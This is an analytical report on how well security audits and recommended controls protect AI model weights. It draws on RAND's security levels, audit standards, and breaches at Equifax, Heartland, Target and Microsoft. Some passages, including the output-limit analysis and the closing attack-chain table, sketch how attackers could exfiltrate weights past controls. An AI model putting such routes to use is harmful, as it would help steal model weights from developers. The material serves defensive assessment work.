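A PCAOB audit examines management's own assessment of its controls. The auditor must also obtain written statements in which management accepts responsibility for the controls and confirms that it has evaluated them against stated criteria. A SOC 2 report likewise includes a statement by management about the system and its controls. These statements make management answerable for its claims, but management also benefits from a good result. Management often supplies the lists from which the auditor draws samples, such as the list of people with access to the weights. If that list omits a contractor, no sample drawn from it can include the contractor, whatever the sample's size.

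An audit opinion can also leave out earlier weaknesses. Under the PCAOB's standard, the opinion applies to a single date, usually the end of the company's financial year. If management replaces a weak control in time for the auditor to test the new one, the auditor doesn't need to test the old one to give that opinion. A developer could similarly fix a serious weakness in October and receive a favourable opinion in December, even if somebody had stolen the weights in March.

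### Equifax: a device that had stopped inspecting traffic

Equifax, one of the three largest consumer credit agencies in the United States, had installed a security control that stopped working long before the company needed it. From May to July 2017, attackers took personal data through the website where consumers dispute entries in their credit records. The breach affected at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress.

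Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of malicious activity. To read encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, a file that identifies a system to others, but its certificate had expired. The device let through encrypted traffic it could no longer read, so the attackers' communications passed without inspection.

According to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), the device had been inactive for 19 months when Equifax updated the certificate on July 29, 2017. Employees immediately noticed suspicious traffic involving an internet address in China. The next day they found several weaknesses in the website's code and further suspicious traffic involving a second address.

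The GAO instead put the certificate's expiry at 10 months before the breach began, according to BreachExchange's *Attackers Made 9,000 Unauthorized Database Queries in Equifax Hack*, a reposted press article about the GAO's findings. That would be mid-2016, while the committee's figure of 19 months would put it at about the beginning of that year. Either way, the certificate expired well before the attackers arrived. They then went undetected in the network for 76 days, according to TechTarget's *What the GAO Report missed about the Equifax data breach*, another article on the GAO's findings.

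An assessor who visited at any time during those 19 months could have confirmed from the purchase records, the network diagram and the device itself that Equifax had a traffic inspection device. Its design was reasonable in outline but seriously flawed, because traffic continued to flow when inspection stopped. A careful reviewer might have caught this by asking what the device would do if its certificate expired.

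Checking whether the device was operating would have exposed the problem quickly. The assessor could have sent a file of made-up personal records out through an encrypted connection and waited for an alarm. Instead, a network administrator found the fault while routinely checking the operating status and configuration of the company's systems, according to the GAO passage quoted by BreachExchange.

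Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, according to HSToday's summary of the congressional findings. Unless the company had many thousands of certificates, even a modest random sample would probably have included an expired one. Another control had failed in a similar way. The company's list of administrators who should receive alerts about new software vulnerabilities was out of date, according to TechTarget.

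It's harder to know how much a working device would have helped. Employees found suspicious traffic immediately after the update, which suggests that they could have noticed the attack much earlier. But the device detected theft rather than preventing it, and some data might have left before anyone responded. The GAO reports that Equifax's own investigation identified four major factors, including how the company separated access to its databases, so the certificate was not the only cause.

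The GAO's staff read documents from Equifax and its security consultant, interviewed officials and observed the physical security at a data centre, but did not independently verify or assess the company's security controls. In NIST's terms, they examined and interviewed but did not test.

### The output limit at SL3

One of RAND's recommendations for SL3 has a numerical goal, which makes it easier to see what each kind of check would establish. RAND suggests three ways to provide the copy-resistant interface that the benchmark requires, and the security team can reject them or add others. One is to let researchers run any code on a secure server that limits how much data can leave it. As an example of a goal, RAND suggests keeping the total output for all users below 1% of the size of the weights per year.

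RAND illustrates this with a server that releases at most 400 KB an hour. In a year, it could release about 3.5 GB, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model, which meets the goal. RAND also describes the limit as about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is about 111 *bytes* per second, nearly nine times as much. Anyone who configures or checks the limit needs to know which figure applies.

In the same passage, RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. Elsewhere in the SL3 benchmark, RAND allows up to 100 people this kind of access. The table shows how much data could leave in a year if every account used its full quota and nothing else limited the total.

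| Limit | Output in a year | Share of a 1 TB model | Share of an effective size of 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| One account at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% |
| 50 accounts at 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% | 600% |
| 100 accounts at 1 GB a month each | 1.2 TB | 120% | 1,200% |

The last column reflects RAND's warning that a thief may not need the whole file. A model often still works well when its weights are stored less precisely, at four bits per number, and in some designs part of the model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the "effective" size of the weights is at most a tenth of their real size. For a 1 TB model, the goal would then be for the server to release no more than 1% of 100 GB, or 1 GB, a year, which is about 114 KB an hour.

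By this stricter measure, even the limit of 400 KB an hour is too high, although the practical risk seems small. A thief would need more than 28 years to take 100 GB at that rate, and RAND considers it unclear whether 1% of a model's weights would be useful. The individual quotas are a much more serious problem, because fifty accounts could together release 100 GB in two months.

An assessor who checks only whether the control is present would look at the settings and find a 1 GB quota on each of the 50 accounts. That limit matches a figure in RAND's text, so the developer would pass.

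The assessor has to judge the design by comparing the settings with the goal. The quotas allow 60% of the model to leave in a year, which is 60 times the goal before any adjustment for effective size. The design is adequate only if the developer also enforces the cap on total output that RAND asks for, so that the individual quotas only divide up a small total. The assessor should also check whether the cap covers every connection data could leave through, and whether the server stops releasing data if the limiting software crashes, since at Equifax traffic kept flowing when inspection stopped.

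To establish operating effectiveness, the assessor needs evidence from the whole year. The assessor could compare the server's count of outgoing data with a separate measurement elsewhere on the network. To re-perform the control, the assessor could submit jobs from several accounts at once that would together exceed the limit on outgoing data, and see whether the server stops them. The assessor would also need to find every period when somebody raised the limit or switched it off, for instance to move data during maintenance.

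Even a brief lapse in a control can give an attacker time to copy a model's weights. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, copying a 1 TB model takes about 13 minutes. A transfer limit that worked for 99.99% of the year was off for about 53 minutes, long enough to copy the model nearly four times. If the lapse fell on a single day, an auditor who checked the logs for 25 randomly chosen days of that year would have about a 93% chance of missing it.

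Even if the limit worked all year without interruption, the assessor still wouldn't know whether it would stop a skilled insider, who might take over an administrator's account and raise the limit, or hide data in a kind of traffic that the software doesn't count. The SL4 benchmark moves the limit into hardware, partly because RAND no longer trusts software alone at that level. To find out whether a particular limit would hold at SL3, people with comparable skills would have to try to defeat it. They would also need permission to look for other copies of the weights, since the easiest way past the limit may be to take a backup from a server that has no limit.

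## Have organisations that passed security audits been breached anyway?

Yes, criminals reached Heartland Payment Systems' card-processing network in May 2008, a month after assessors had certified the company's security. Other criminals broke into the retailer Target in November 2013, about two months after its certification. In 2023 a group associated with the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials on a Microsoft cloud service, although the US government has its own security requirements for such services.

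Heartland and Target held certificates under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of requirements for companies that handle card payments. The card networks, including Visa and MasterCard, approve private firms to assess companies against the standard. In 2009 there were about 100 such firms.

### Heartland: a flaw that several assessments missed

Heartland passed card payments from businesses to the card networks, and by 2009 it handled 4.2 billion transactions a year. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, described the breach at a workshop held by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) records his account, which is the company's version of events rather than the finding of an independent inquiry.

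The attackers got into Heartland by SQL injection. They typed database commands into a form on a web page, and the badly written page passed them to a database, which ran them. The form's code was about eight years old. Annual internal and external audits and the company's continuous monitoring had all missed the flaw, and assessors had certified Heartland several times while the flaw was there.

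The attackers first used the flaw in late 2007 to enter the corporate network. They then spent almost six months evading several antivirus products while looking for a way into the separate network that processed payments. There they installed a sniffer, a program that copies data passing through a network, and collected card numbers and expiry dates. The theft may have exposed more than 100 million cards.

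Assessors certified Heartland in April 2008. If Carr's dates are right, the attackers were already inside its corporate network by then. Carr later advised companies to give auditors a scope wide enough to catch attacks that start on one network and spread to another. At an AI developer, such an attack might start from a researcher's account on the office network.

Heartland's attackers probably belong in OC3, RAND's class for crime syndicates and insiders. Their concealed work lasted six months, longer than the several weeks that OC2 allows, although Carr's account doesn't give the group's size or budget. But Carr said that criminals had used the same method to break in many times in the months before, and he thought that assessors might have found the flaw if their firms had shared more information about recent attacks.

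That may be optimistic. Heartland had to hire a specialist investigator, who needed six weeks to find the cause of the breach despite knowing that somebody had broken in. An assessor on a routine visit has much less reason to suspect one old web form.

Heartland might also have lost the data even if it had met every requirement. The attackers put their sniffer at a point where the rules allowed unencrypted card data, according to American Banker's *Heartland Breach Highlights Processing's New Data Risks* (2009). Carr responded by promoting encryption of card data along its whole route, which was more than the standard required.

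### Target: working alarms and no response

The main official account of the Target breach is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and expert analyses before Target finished its forensic examination, so several steps of the attack remain uncertain.

Target's chief financial officer testified that the company received its PCI DSS certification in September 2013. Its annual report describes a narrower scope, stating that an outside assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" to be compliant.

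The attackers came in through another part of the network. Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor in Pennsylvania, had remote access to Target's systems for billing, contracts and project management. At least two months before the breach, the attackers sent Fazio infected emails and stole its login. Fazio reportedly relied on a free anti-malware product that didn't scan in real time. RAND lists the breach as an example of a supply chain attack but says the attackers got in through the stores' heating and cooling system. According to the committee, they used the contractor's login, probably for a billing system.

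The attackers entered Target's network on November 12. Nobody has publicly explained how they got from there to the tills, but they may have used a default account that came with management software. By the end of the month they had installed malware on most of the tills, where it copied card data from memory while the data was unencrypted. From December 2 they sent 11 GB of data to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia. They took details of about 40 million cards and contact details for up to 70 million customers.

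Target had firewalls, malware detection, intrusion detection and tools to prevent data loss. Unlike the traffic inspection device at Equifax, some of these were working:

- Around November 28, antivirus software detected malicious activity on a server that the attackers were using.
- On November 30, a separate detection system made by FireEye sent an urgent alert when the attackers installed the malware that would carry the data out.
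- On December 2 and 3, the same system sent further alerts when the attackers updated that malware. It also reportedly identified the outside servers to which the data would go.

Target's security staff didn't act on the alerts and had not let the FireEye system delete malware automatically. The committee's staff suggest that an alert with the generic name "malware.binary" might have looked like a false alarm if the system produced many of them. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department on December 12.

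To test the detection system properly, an assessor would have had to set off an alert with a harmless file and see whether anyone investigated. Several entries on RAND's SL3 list, such as automated detection of unusual activity, need the same kind of test, because an alert protects the weights only if somebody responds before the copying is finished. A developer might have only minutes to respond, whereas Target had about two weeks to interrupt the theft.

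The attackers may not have needed many resources. Versions of the till malware sold on criminal forums for $1,800 to $2,300, which is within the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation. A director at the security company McAfee called the malware "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security described it as "incredibly sophisticated". The operation lasted about three months from the theft of the login, so it could fall under OC2 or OC3.

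PCI DSS required two-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity) for remote access to payment networks. Target's billing system wasn't technically part of a payment network, and a former manager said Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second factor. The assessor could therefore have been right about the payment network without having any reason to examine the login that the attackers used.

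### Microsoft: missing controls that the rules didn't consistently require

Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for the group that broke into its email service, had far greater means. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged the operation consistent with a highly sophisticated state attacker. The Board was a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated major incidents. In RAND's terms the operation was OC4 or OC5, but its methods alone aren't enough to tell which.

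Storm-0558 had stolen a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to issue digital passes to users who have logged in. Anyone with the key can make passes for other people's accounts. Microsoft had created this one in 2016 for consumer accounts and intended to retire it in March 2021. Two failures made it much more useful to the attackers:

- Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand. It stopped doing so in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage, and had no automatic alert for keys that were getting too old. The 2016 key still worked in 2023.
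- Microsoft had set up a common service that listed the keys for both consumer and business accounts, but hadn't adequately updated the software that told them apart. Its business email therefore accepted passes signed with a consumer key.

With the stolen key and the second of these flaws, Storm-0558 could get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. It broke into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

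Microsoft hadn't noticed the intrusion when the State Department discovered it in June 2023 through an alert that the department's own staff had written. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said publicly that the attackers had probably taken the key from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the attackers had obtained the key, and it didn't have the logs to find out.

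The Microsoft breach is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights than the payment cases are, because encrypted weights also depend on a short key. A limit on outgoing data would hardly slow the theft of that key. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for all such keys to be kept in a key management system. Microsoft's experience suggests that an assessor should also find out how old each key is, which systems accept it, and whether the developer could reconstruct who had used it. The Board recommended that cloud providers keep logs of access to each key for as long as it is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

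#### Which audit did Microsoft pass?

US agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to assess cloud services, and RAND's SL4 benchmark includes compliance with its "High" standards. This overlap does not by itself show that a state attacker has already beaten a system with this part of SL4.

But FedRAMP authorises particular services rather than whole companies. The intrusion counts against FedRAMP High only if the affected email services held that authorisation and it covered the consumer login system the key came from. The Board's findings don't establish either, and an assessor of a government email service might not have examined a consumer system.

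More broadly, the Cyber Safety Review Board criticised existing government requirements because they "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". Tokens are the passes described above. A supplier could therefore meet the requirements without having the controls that mattered most in this attack. The Board recommended that NIST update the catalogue of controls that FedRAMP draws on, and that FedRAMP periodically re-examine its older authorisations.

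FedRAMP has since changed its labels. According to *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, the former High baseline is now Class D, and a class indicates the depth, frequency and quality of a supplier's certification data rather than how secure its service is. If so, an assessor can learn more from the FedRAMP item on the SL4 list about the evidence behind a service than about which attackers the service would stop.

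The Board listed eight security practices, each already in use at one or more major cloud providers, and judged that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. Google, for example, records the credentials it issues in a database wherever possible, so that it can recognise one it never issued. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

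It's less clear that Storm-0558 would have failed altogether. Almost as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, the group began sending phishing emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes. The missing controls would probably have closed one very effective route, but we can't tell from the Board's review whether others would have worked.

### "They weren't compliant at the time"

When a company that passed an audit is breached, defenders of the standard often reply that the company had stopped complying before the attack. For example, *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009), a note by the law firm Fox Rothschild, says that an audit found Heartland compliant in April 2008, but "sometime after that, Heartland fell out of compliance".

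Visa took a similar position. Heartland's annual report, quoted in *Heartland’s annual report to SEC reveals more investigations* (2009), states that Visa had investigated the intrusion and believed Heartland was violating Visa's operating rules. Visa therefore removed the company from its published list of compliant service providers. The list dated March 12, 2009 omitted Heartland, according to *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009). Heartland was due to return to the list on May 4, after passing a new assessment.

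The reply can be fair. If a company switches off its firewall a week after the assessment, a breach through that gap is little evidence against the standard. At Target, for example, the attackers may have used a default account, and PCI DSS required companies to change or remove unneeded default accounts. If investigators confirmed that someone added the account after the September assessment, neither the standard nor the assessor would be to blame.

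It's harder to believe that Heartland fell out of compliance between the assessment and the attack. The company said in a statement quoted by the trade publication Electronic Payments International that "nothing significant was changed" in its system between the April certification and the May intrusion into its payment network. Heartland had an interest in saying so, but according to Carr, the flaw that let the attackers in was years old.

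If the standard allowed that flaw, attackers breached a compliant company. If the standard forbade it, Heartland wasn't compliant in April either, and assessors had wrongly certified it several times. The second explanation avoids blaming the standard but makes the certificates look less reliable.

The table applies the reply to the main weaknesses in the three cases.

| Weakness | Did the rules forbid it? | Does the reply work? |
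|---|---|---|
| Heartland: flaw in an old web form | Visa believed that Heartland had broken its rules, but the quoted passage doesn't name the requirement | Only by conceding that assessors missed the flaw repeatedly |
| Heartland: unencrypted card data where the attackers put the sniffer | No | No |
| Target: contractor's login without a second factor | Apparently not, because the billing system was outside the payment network | No |
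| Target: default account, if the attackers used one | Yes | Yes, if the account appeared after the assessment |
| Microsoft: signing key kept past its retirement date | Government requirements didn't consistently cover key management | Not in general |

#### When a breach becomes the proof of non-compliance

The reply can't be proved wrong if people treat the breach itself as evidence that the company wasn't compliant. They can then say that no compliant company has ever been breached, because they count every victim as non-compliant. That claim doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a certificate today.

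RBS WorldPay, another payment processor, comes close to this. It received its PCI report from a qualified assessor in June 2008, and in November it suffered a breach that exposed data on up to 1.5 million cardholders. A spokesperson told Electronic Payments International that Visa had asked for a new certificate "because of the recent data security compromise" and would probably take the company off its list. Visa did remove it, then reinstated it after it passed its annual assessment in early May 2009. By the company's account, Visa asked for the new certificate because of the breach rather than because the company had failed any particular requirement.

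Visa investigated Heartland, so its view of that case rested on more than the fact of the breach. But few companies meet every requirement of a large standard every day, so an investigation after a breach is a poor test of the reply unless somebody examines companies that haven't been breached just as closely.

Suppose a standard has 250 requirements, and a well-run company has a 99% chance of meeting each one on a given day, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 250 is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. A thorough investigator would therefore find a violation at about 92% of such companies, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Finding violations at all of ten breached companies would be only weak evidence that compliant companies don't get breached, because ten such companies picked at random would give the same result about 43% of the time.

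To be convincing, the reply would therefore have to name the requirement that the company violated, give evidence that the violation began after the assessment, and explain how it helped the attackers. Without that explanation, the violation might be unrelated to the theft, such as an expired training record.

Even a convincing reply is of limited use to someone who has to rely on an audit. Before a breach, a customer or regulator can see the certificate but not whether the company has stayed compliant since. If companies often fall out of compliance within weeks, or assessors often miss serious violations, a certificate is weak evidence of security however good the standard is.

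The same argument could arise over stolen model weights, because the SL3 benchmark requires a developer's decoy systems to be "effective". If a thief avoided the decoys, the assessor could say that they weren't effective, so the developer had never met the benchmark. To prevent this, the assessor would need to define "effective" in writing beforehand, for example by requiring staff to respond within ten minutes when a tester touches any decoy. A later theft could then be evidence that the benchmark is inadequate, rather than just a reason to decide that the developer hadn't met it.

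### No breach rate from three cases

These breaches show that a company can pass a security audit and still be insecure. They don't show how often audited companies are breached, or whether unaudited companies are breached more often. All three cases are well known because the victims were large and the thefts serious, while audited companies that avoid a breach don't attract public investigations.

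Large retailers and payment processors would normally have had PCI DSS certificates, because card companies required merchants to meet the standard before they could process card payments. Those that were breached would therefore usually have had certificates too, even if certification prevented nine attacks out of ten.

The cases are also only indirect evidence about RAND's benchmarks, because no assessor had checked any of the three companies against them. The benchmarks include several measures aimed at similar weaknesses. For example, SL1 calls for multifactor authentication, and SL3 requires suppliers' security to match the organisation's own. A company that had actually applied these measures everywhere would have been harder to enter through a contractor's stolen password. Estimating how much harder would require data on breach rates across many companies, including those that were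 not breached.

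## Do the recommended controls lower the chance of a breach, and against whom?

Several basic controls probably lower the chance of a breach by ordinary criminals, although estimates of how much vary widely. The evidence comes mainly from insurance claims and company surveys, and it concerns measures near the bottom of RAND's lists, such as prompt software updates and multifactor authentication (MFA). There is much less evidence about attacks by a team of ten professionals who spend months on one target, and almost none about attacks by state agencies.

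### Insurance claims

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. Marsh's *Using cybersecurity analytics to prioritize cybersecurity investments* reports that the comparison used hundreds of completed questionnaires. About 9.6% of organisations had an event, meaning that they made a claim or told the insurer about an incident that might lead to one.

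For each control, the analysts divided the share of organisations without it that had an event by the share of organisations with it that had one. A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to have an event.

| Control | Organisations that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings across systems ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Management of administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
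| A target of fixing high-severity software flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| A target of fixing critical software flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |

The figure for hardening is uncertain because only 4% of organisations lacked it. If the overall rate of 9.6% applies, the ratio implies that about 45% of organisations without hardening had an event, compared with 8% of those with it. In a sample of 500, that would be nine of the 20 organisations without hardening. If four of those nine had avoided an event by chance, the ratio would have been about 3.

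Surprisingly, organisations that required multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts had slightly more events than those that didn't, with a ratio of 0.85. Only organisations that also required it for remote logins and for their most sensitive data did better, with a combined ratio of 1.44.

Marsh McLennan, which earns money from arranging insurance and advising clients on risk, carried out the study. It tested each control separately, so the ratio for one control partly reflects the other controls an organisation had.

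The UK government reports a much larger effect for Cyber Essentials, a scheme it runs to certify that organisations have basic protections against "the most common cyber attacks on the internet" (*Cyber Essentials scheme*). A minister said in 2024 that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, according to the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government published, cites an earlier figure of 80%, from a comparison with organisations that held the same insurance policy but no certificate. That is according to *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) by CyberSmart, which sells certification.

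### Better-run organisations adopt more controls

The 92% figure may partly reflect which organisations seek a certificate, although the UK government said in a later press release that it proves the scheme works. Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Such a small group may well have more careful managers and better technical staff, who would have prevented some breaches without the scheme.

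*Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a case that partly avoids this problem. A large wealth management company asked all of the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get certified, and security incidents fell by around 80%. Because the company asked every business, the result depends less on which ones would have volunteered. But other changes during the same period could have contributed to the fall.

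Some of the insurance results probably reflect good management as well as the controls themselves. In Marsh McLennan's 2023 data, a seven-day target for fixing high-severity flaws was associated with a bigger difference in events than the same target for critical flaws, which are more dangerous. An organisation that fixes even the less serious flaws within a week is probably well run in general.

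The 2025 update from the broker Marsh, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, has a similar result. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals mainly help after an intruder has got in. Marsh suggests that planning also encourages good security habits and better use of other controls, but organisations that already had those habits may be more likely to rehearse.

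Woods and Seymour (2024) review 18 studies from universities and industry in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA has no obvious effect on whether a victim can restore its files, so Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations with MFA were also better prepared in other ways. None of the 18 studies randomly assigned controls to organisations, which would have separated the effect of the controls from that of other preparation. Woods and Seymour both list the cyber insurer Coalition, which has an interest in the findings, among their affiliations.

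### Attacked organisations buy more security

A second bias can make good controls look useless or even harmful. Large, well-known organisations attract more attacks and spend more on security, and many increase that spending after a breach. A simple comparison can therefore show more incidents at organisations with more controls.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues first found this in an official survey of Israeli companies, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023). They studied 993 companies that knew of a 2017 government directive on cybersecurity. Each company reported which of 20 controls it had and whether it had handled an attack in the past 12 months. The researchers picked out six basic controls: a strong password policy, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

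| Share of companies that handled an attack | Fully implemented the directive | Implemented it partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

In both columns, companies with all six controls reported more attacks. To separate cause from effect, Gandal and colleagues used full implementation of the directive as an instrumental variable, something that affects attacks only by changing how many controls a company has. They reasoned that companies implementing the directive were more vigilant and had mostly adopted their controls before the attacks in the survey.

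After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, companies that fully implemented the directive were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six controls and about 6 points less likely to have handled an attack. If the controls account for that whole 6-point difference, having all six lowers the chance of handling an attack by about 38 points (6 ÷ 0.15, using unrounded figures). For the companies most at risk, which were large, had high revenue, sold online and used cloud services, the estimated chance falls from 80% to 42%.

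This is probably the best evidence that basic controls prevent attacks, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 22 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5.

The method also assumes that vigilance reduces attacks only through the controls a company has. A vigilant company may also configure those controls better and watch them more closely, so part of the 38 points could come from how well companies ran their controls rather than which ones they had. Gandal and colleagues expect an error in the other direction, because some companies may have implemented the directive only after an attack. The US National Science Foundation and the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation funded the work.

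More recent evidence confirms that victims buy security products after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026), a working paper with the same two funders, compared 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018, the future victims had products in an average of 1.87 of 12 security categories, and the others had products in 2.01. By 2022, the victims had products in 4.31 categories and the others in 3.59. Someone who saw only the 2022 figures might mistakenly conclude that security products raise the risk of a ransomware attack.

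In the 2018 figures, future victims owned nearly the same range of products as other organisations, which is also mildly discouraging for anyone who relies on lists of controls. But the margin of error is about half a category either way, and the database records which products an organisation has installed, not how well it uses them.

### Self-reported controls and undetected breaches

The Israeli survey and Marsh McLennan's study both rely on what organisations say about their own security. Insurers can see little of their clients' internal systems, as Pain and Romanosky (2026) point out in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body.

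A control can look less effective than it is if some organisations falsely claim to have it. Suppose a control cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 5%, but 30% of the organisations that claim to have it don't. Each year, 9.5% of the organisations claiming to have it will be breached, so the control will seem to about halve the risk when it actually cuts the risk by three-quarters. An auditor's confirmation that a control is in place could therefore be better evidence than the same answer on a questionnaire.

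Ideally, the auditor would also check how thoroughly the organisation used the control. Woods and Seymour conclude that how organisations implement a control seems to matter more than whether they have it. In Marsh's 2025 results, each additional 25% of staff computers with software to detect and respond to attacks was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. An organisation could truthfully say it had this software after installing it on only a quarter of its computers.

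Undetected breaches cause a different error, because an organisation that never notices an intruder files no claim and reports no incident, so it counts as secure. Better monitoring may raise the number of recorded incidents, because it finds intruders that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Which attackers do the studies cover?

None of these studies sorts attackers into RAND's classes. Most of the attacks in them were probably OC1 or OC2, because such attacks are cheap enough to try on thousands of organisations. Pain and Romanosky report that many incidents still begin with phishing, weak passwords, unpatched software or badly configured systems. Nearly half of the recorded incidents in 2024 involved ransomware or floods of traffic meant to take a service offline. Some ransomware groups have the people and money of an OC3 operation but may put only an OC2 effort into any one victim.

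A control can work well against attackers who don't mind which target they hit, because they move on to an easier one. Someone who wants a particular model's weights has few other places to get them. Attackers who choose their target also look for whatever weaknesses remain. Woods and Seymour make a related criticism of an earlier test of Cyber Essentials, in which researchers imagined four companies and drew 200 software flaws at random. The scheme's controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws that affected the companies. But real attackers don't choose flaws at random, and they exploit only about 5% of known flaws.

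Google's study of its users' accounts, which Woods and Seymour also review, is one of the few that measured the same control against different kinds of attack. MFA tied to a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks, so targeted attacks succeeded four times as often (24% compared with 6%). Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 27% at the lower rate and 75% at the higher one. Google was evaluating its own product, but that gave it no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference.

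### What carries over to SL3

The basic controls still matter at SL3. An OC3 team of ten professionals will use a known flaw or a stolen password if that works, because it is easier than finding a zero-day. A developer without these controls is exposed to OC3 attackers as well as weaker ones.

The benefit of each control depends on which attacks it blocks. Fast updates, one of the most effective measures in Woods and Seymour's review, don't protect against zero-days. MFA doesn't stop an employee who logs in normally and copies the weights. Monitoring may work better against such attacks, because defenders have more chances to notice an operation that lasts for months, but it only helps if they act on the alerts.

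The studies provide hardly any evidence about the controls that distinguish SL3 from the lower levels. The 12 areas in Marsh McLennan's questionnaire include backups, email filtering and staff training, but none is specifically about interfaces that prevent copying, limits on outgoing data or approval by two people. Too few companies hold a single file as valuable as model weights for insurers to have useful statistics about such thefts. The 2025 Marsh study is a partial exception, because organisations that ran response exercises and red-team tests had better outcomes, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), though better management could explain the difference.

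### Why the statistics can't settle OC4 and OC5

State operations against any one company are rare, and many are never discovered, so it is nearly impossible to measure from ordinary breach data how well controls work against them.

In a hypothetical year, criminals breach 100 of 1,000 organisations without the controls and 20 of 1,000 with the full set. States target five organisations in each group, and victims notice one state breach in five. If the controls have no effect on states, there will be 101 recorded breaches without the controls and 21 with them, a reduction of 79%. If the controls stop every state operation, there will be 101 and 20, a reduction of 80%. Nobody could distinguish these results with a realistic survey. The 92% figure for Cyber Essentials could likewise occur whether the scheme stopped every state operation or none.

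The same confirmed list of controls can therefore justify very different degrees of confidence, depending on the attacker. Suppose assessors confirm the list at 50 of 100 developers. The numbers below are again invented, but they follow the pattern we would expect if the controls mostly block cheap attacks.

| Attacker | Developers that would withstand it | Of these, developers with the full list | Chance of withstanding it, given the full list |
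|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 60 | 47 | 94% |
| OC3 | 20 | 18 | 36% |
| OC5 | 1 | 1 | 2% |

Confirming that the recommended controls are in place raises the estimated chance of resisting an attack by amateurs from 60% to 94%, which is enough for many practical decisions. For an attack by the most heavily funded state operations, it raises the chance only from 1% to 2%.

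## How do attackers combine weaknesses across controls that each pass?

Attackers use what they get from one weakness to exploit the next. For instance, they may learn from a stolen document which employees hold an important key, then get the key using a password recorded on one employee's home computer. Every control along the route can work as intended without stopping them. Neither studies that test one control at a time nor RAND's feasibility scores can measure this risk.

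### Attack chains and attack graphs

Security researchers break an attack into states and steps. A state is everything the attacker controls at a given moment, such as a laptop, an account or a key. A step is an action that moves the attacker to a new state, and its prerequisites are the conditions it needs to work. An attack graph maps the possible states and the steps between them. An attack chain is any route through the graph from the attacker's starting point to the weights.

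In a hypothetical example, an AI developer hires contractors to write software tests, which a server runs automatically every night. One test checks that the company can restore its backups, so the server's account can read the backup store, which contains encrypted copies of the weights.

| Step | Prerequisite | What the attacker can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Infect a contractor's computer | The contractor opens a malicious file | Edit test scripts |
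| Add a command to a script | Permission to edit test scripts | Run commands as the test server |
| Request the weights and their key | The test server's account can read backups | Read the weights on the test server |
| Send the weights out | The test server can reach the internet to download updates | Run the model elsewhere |

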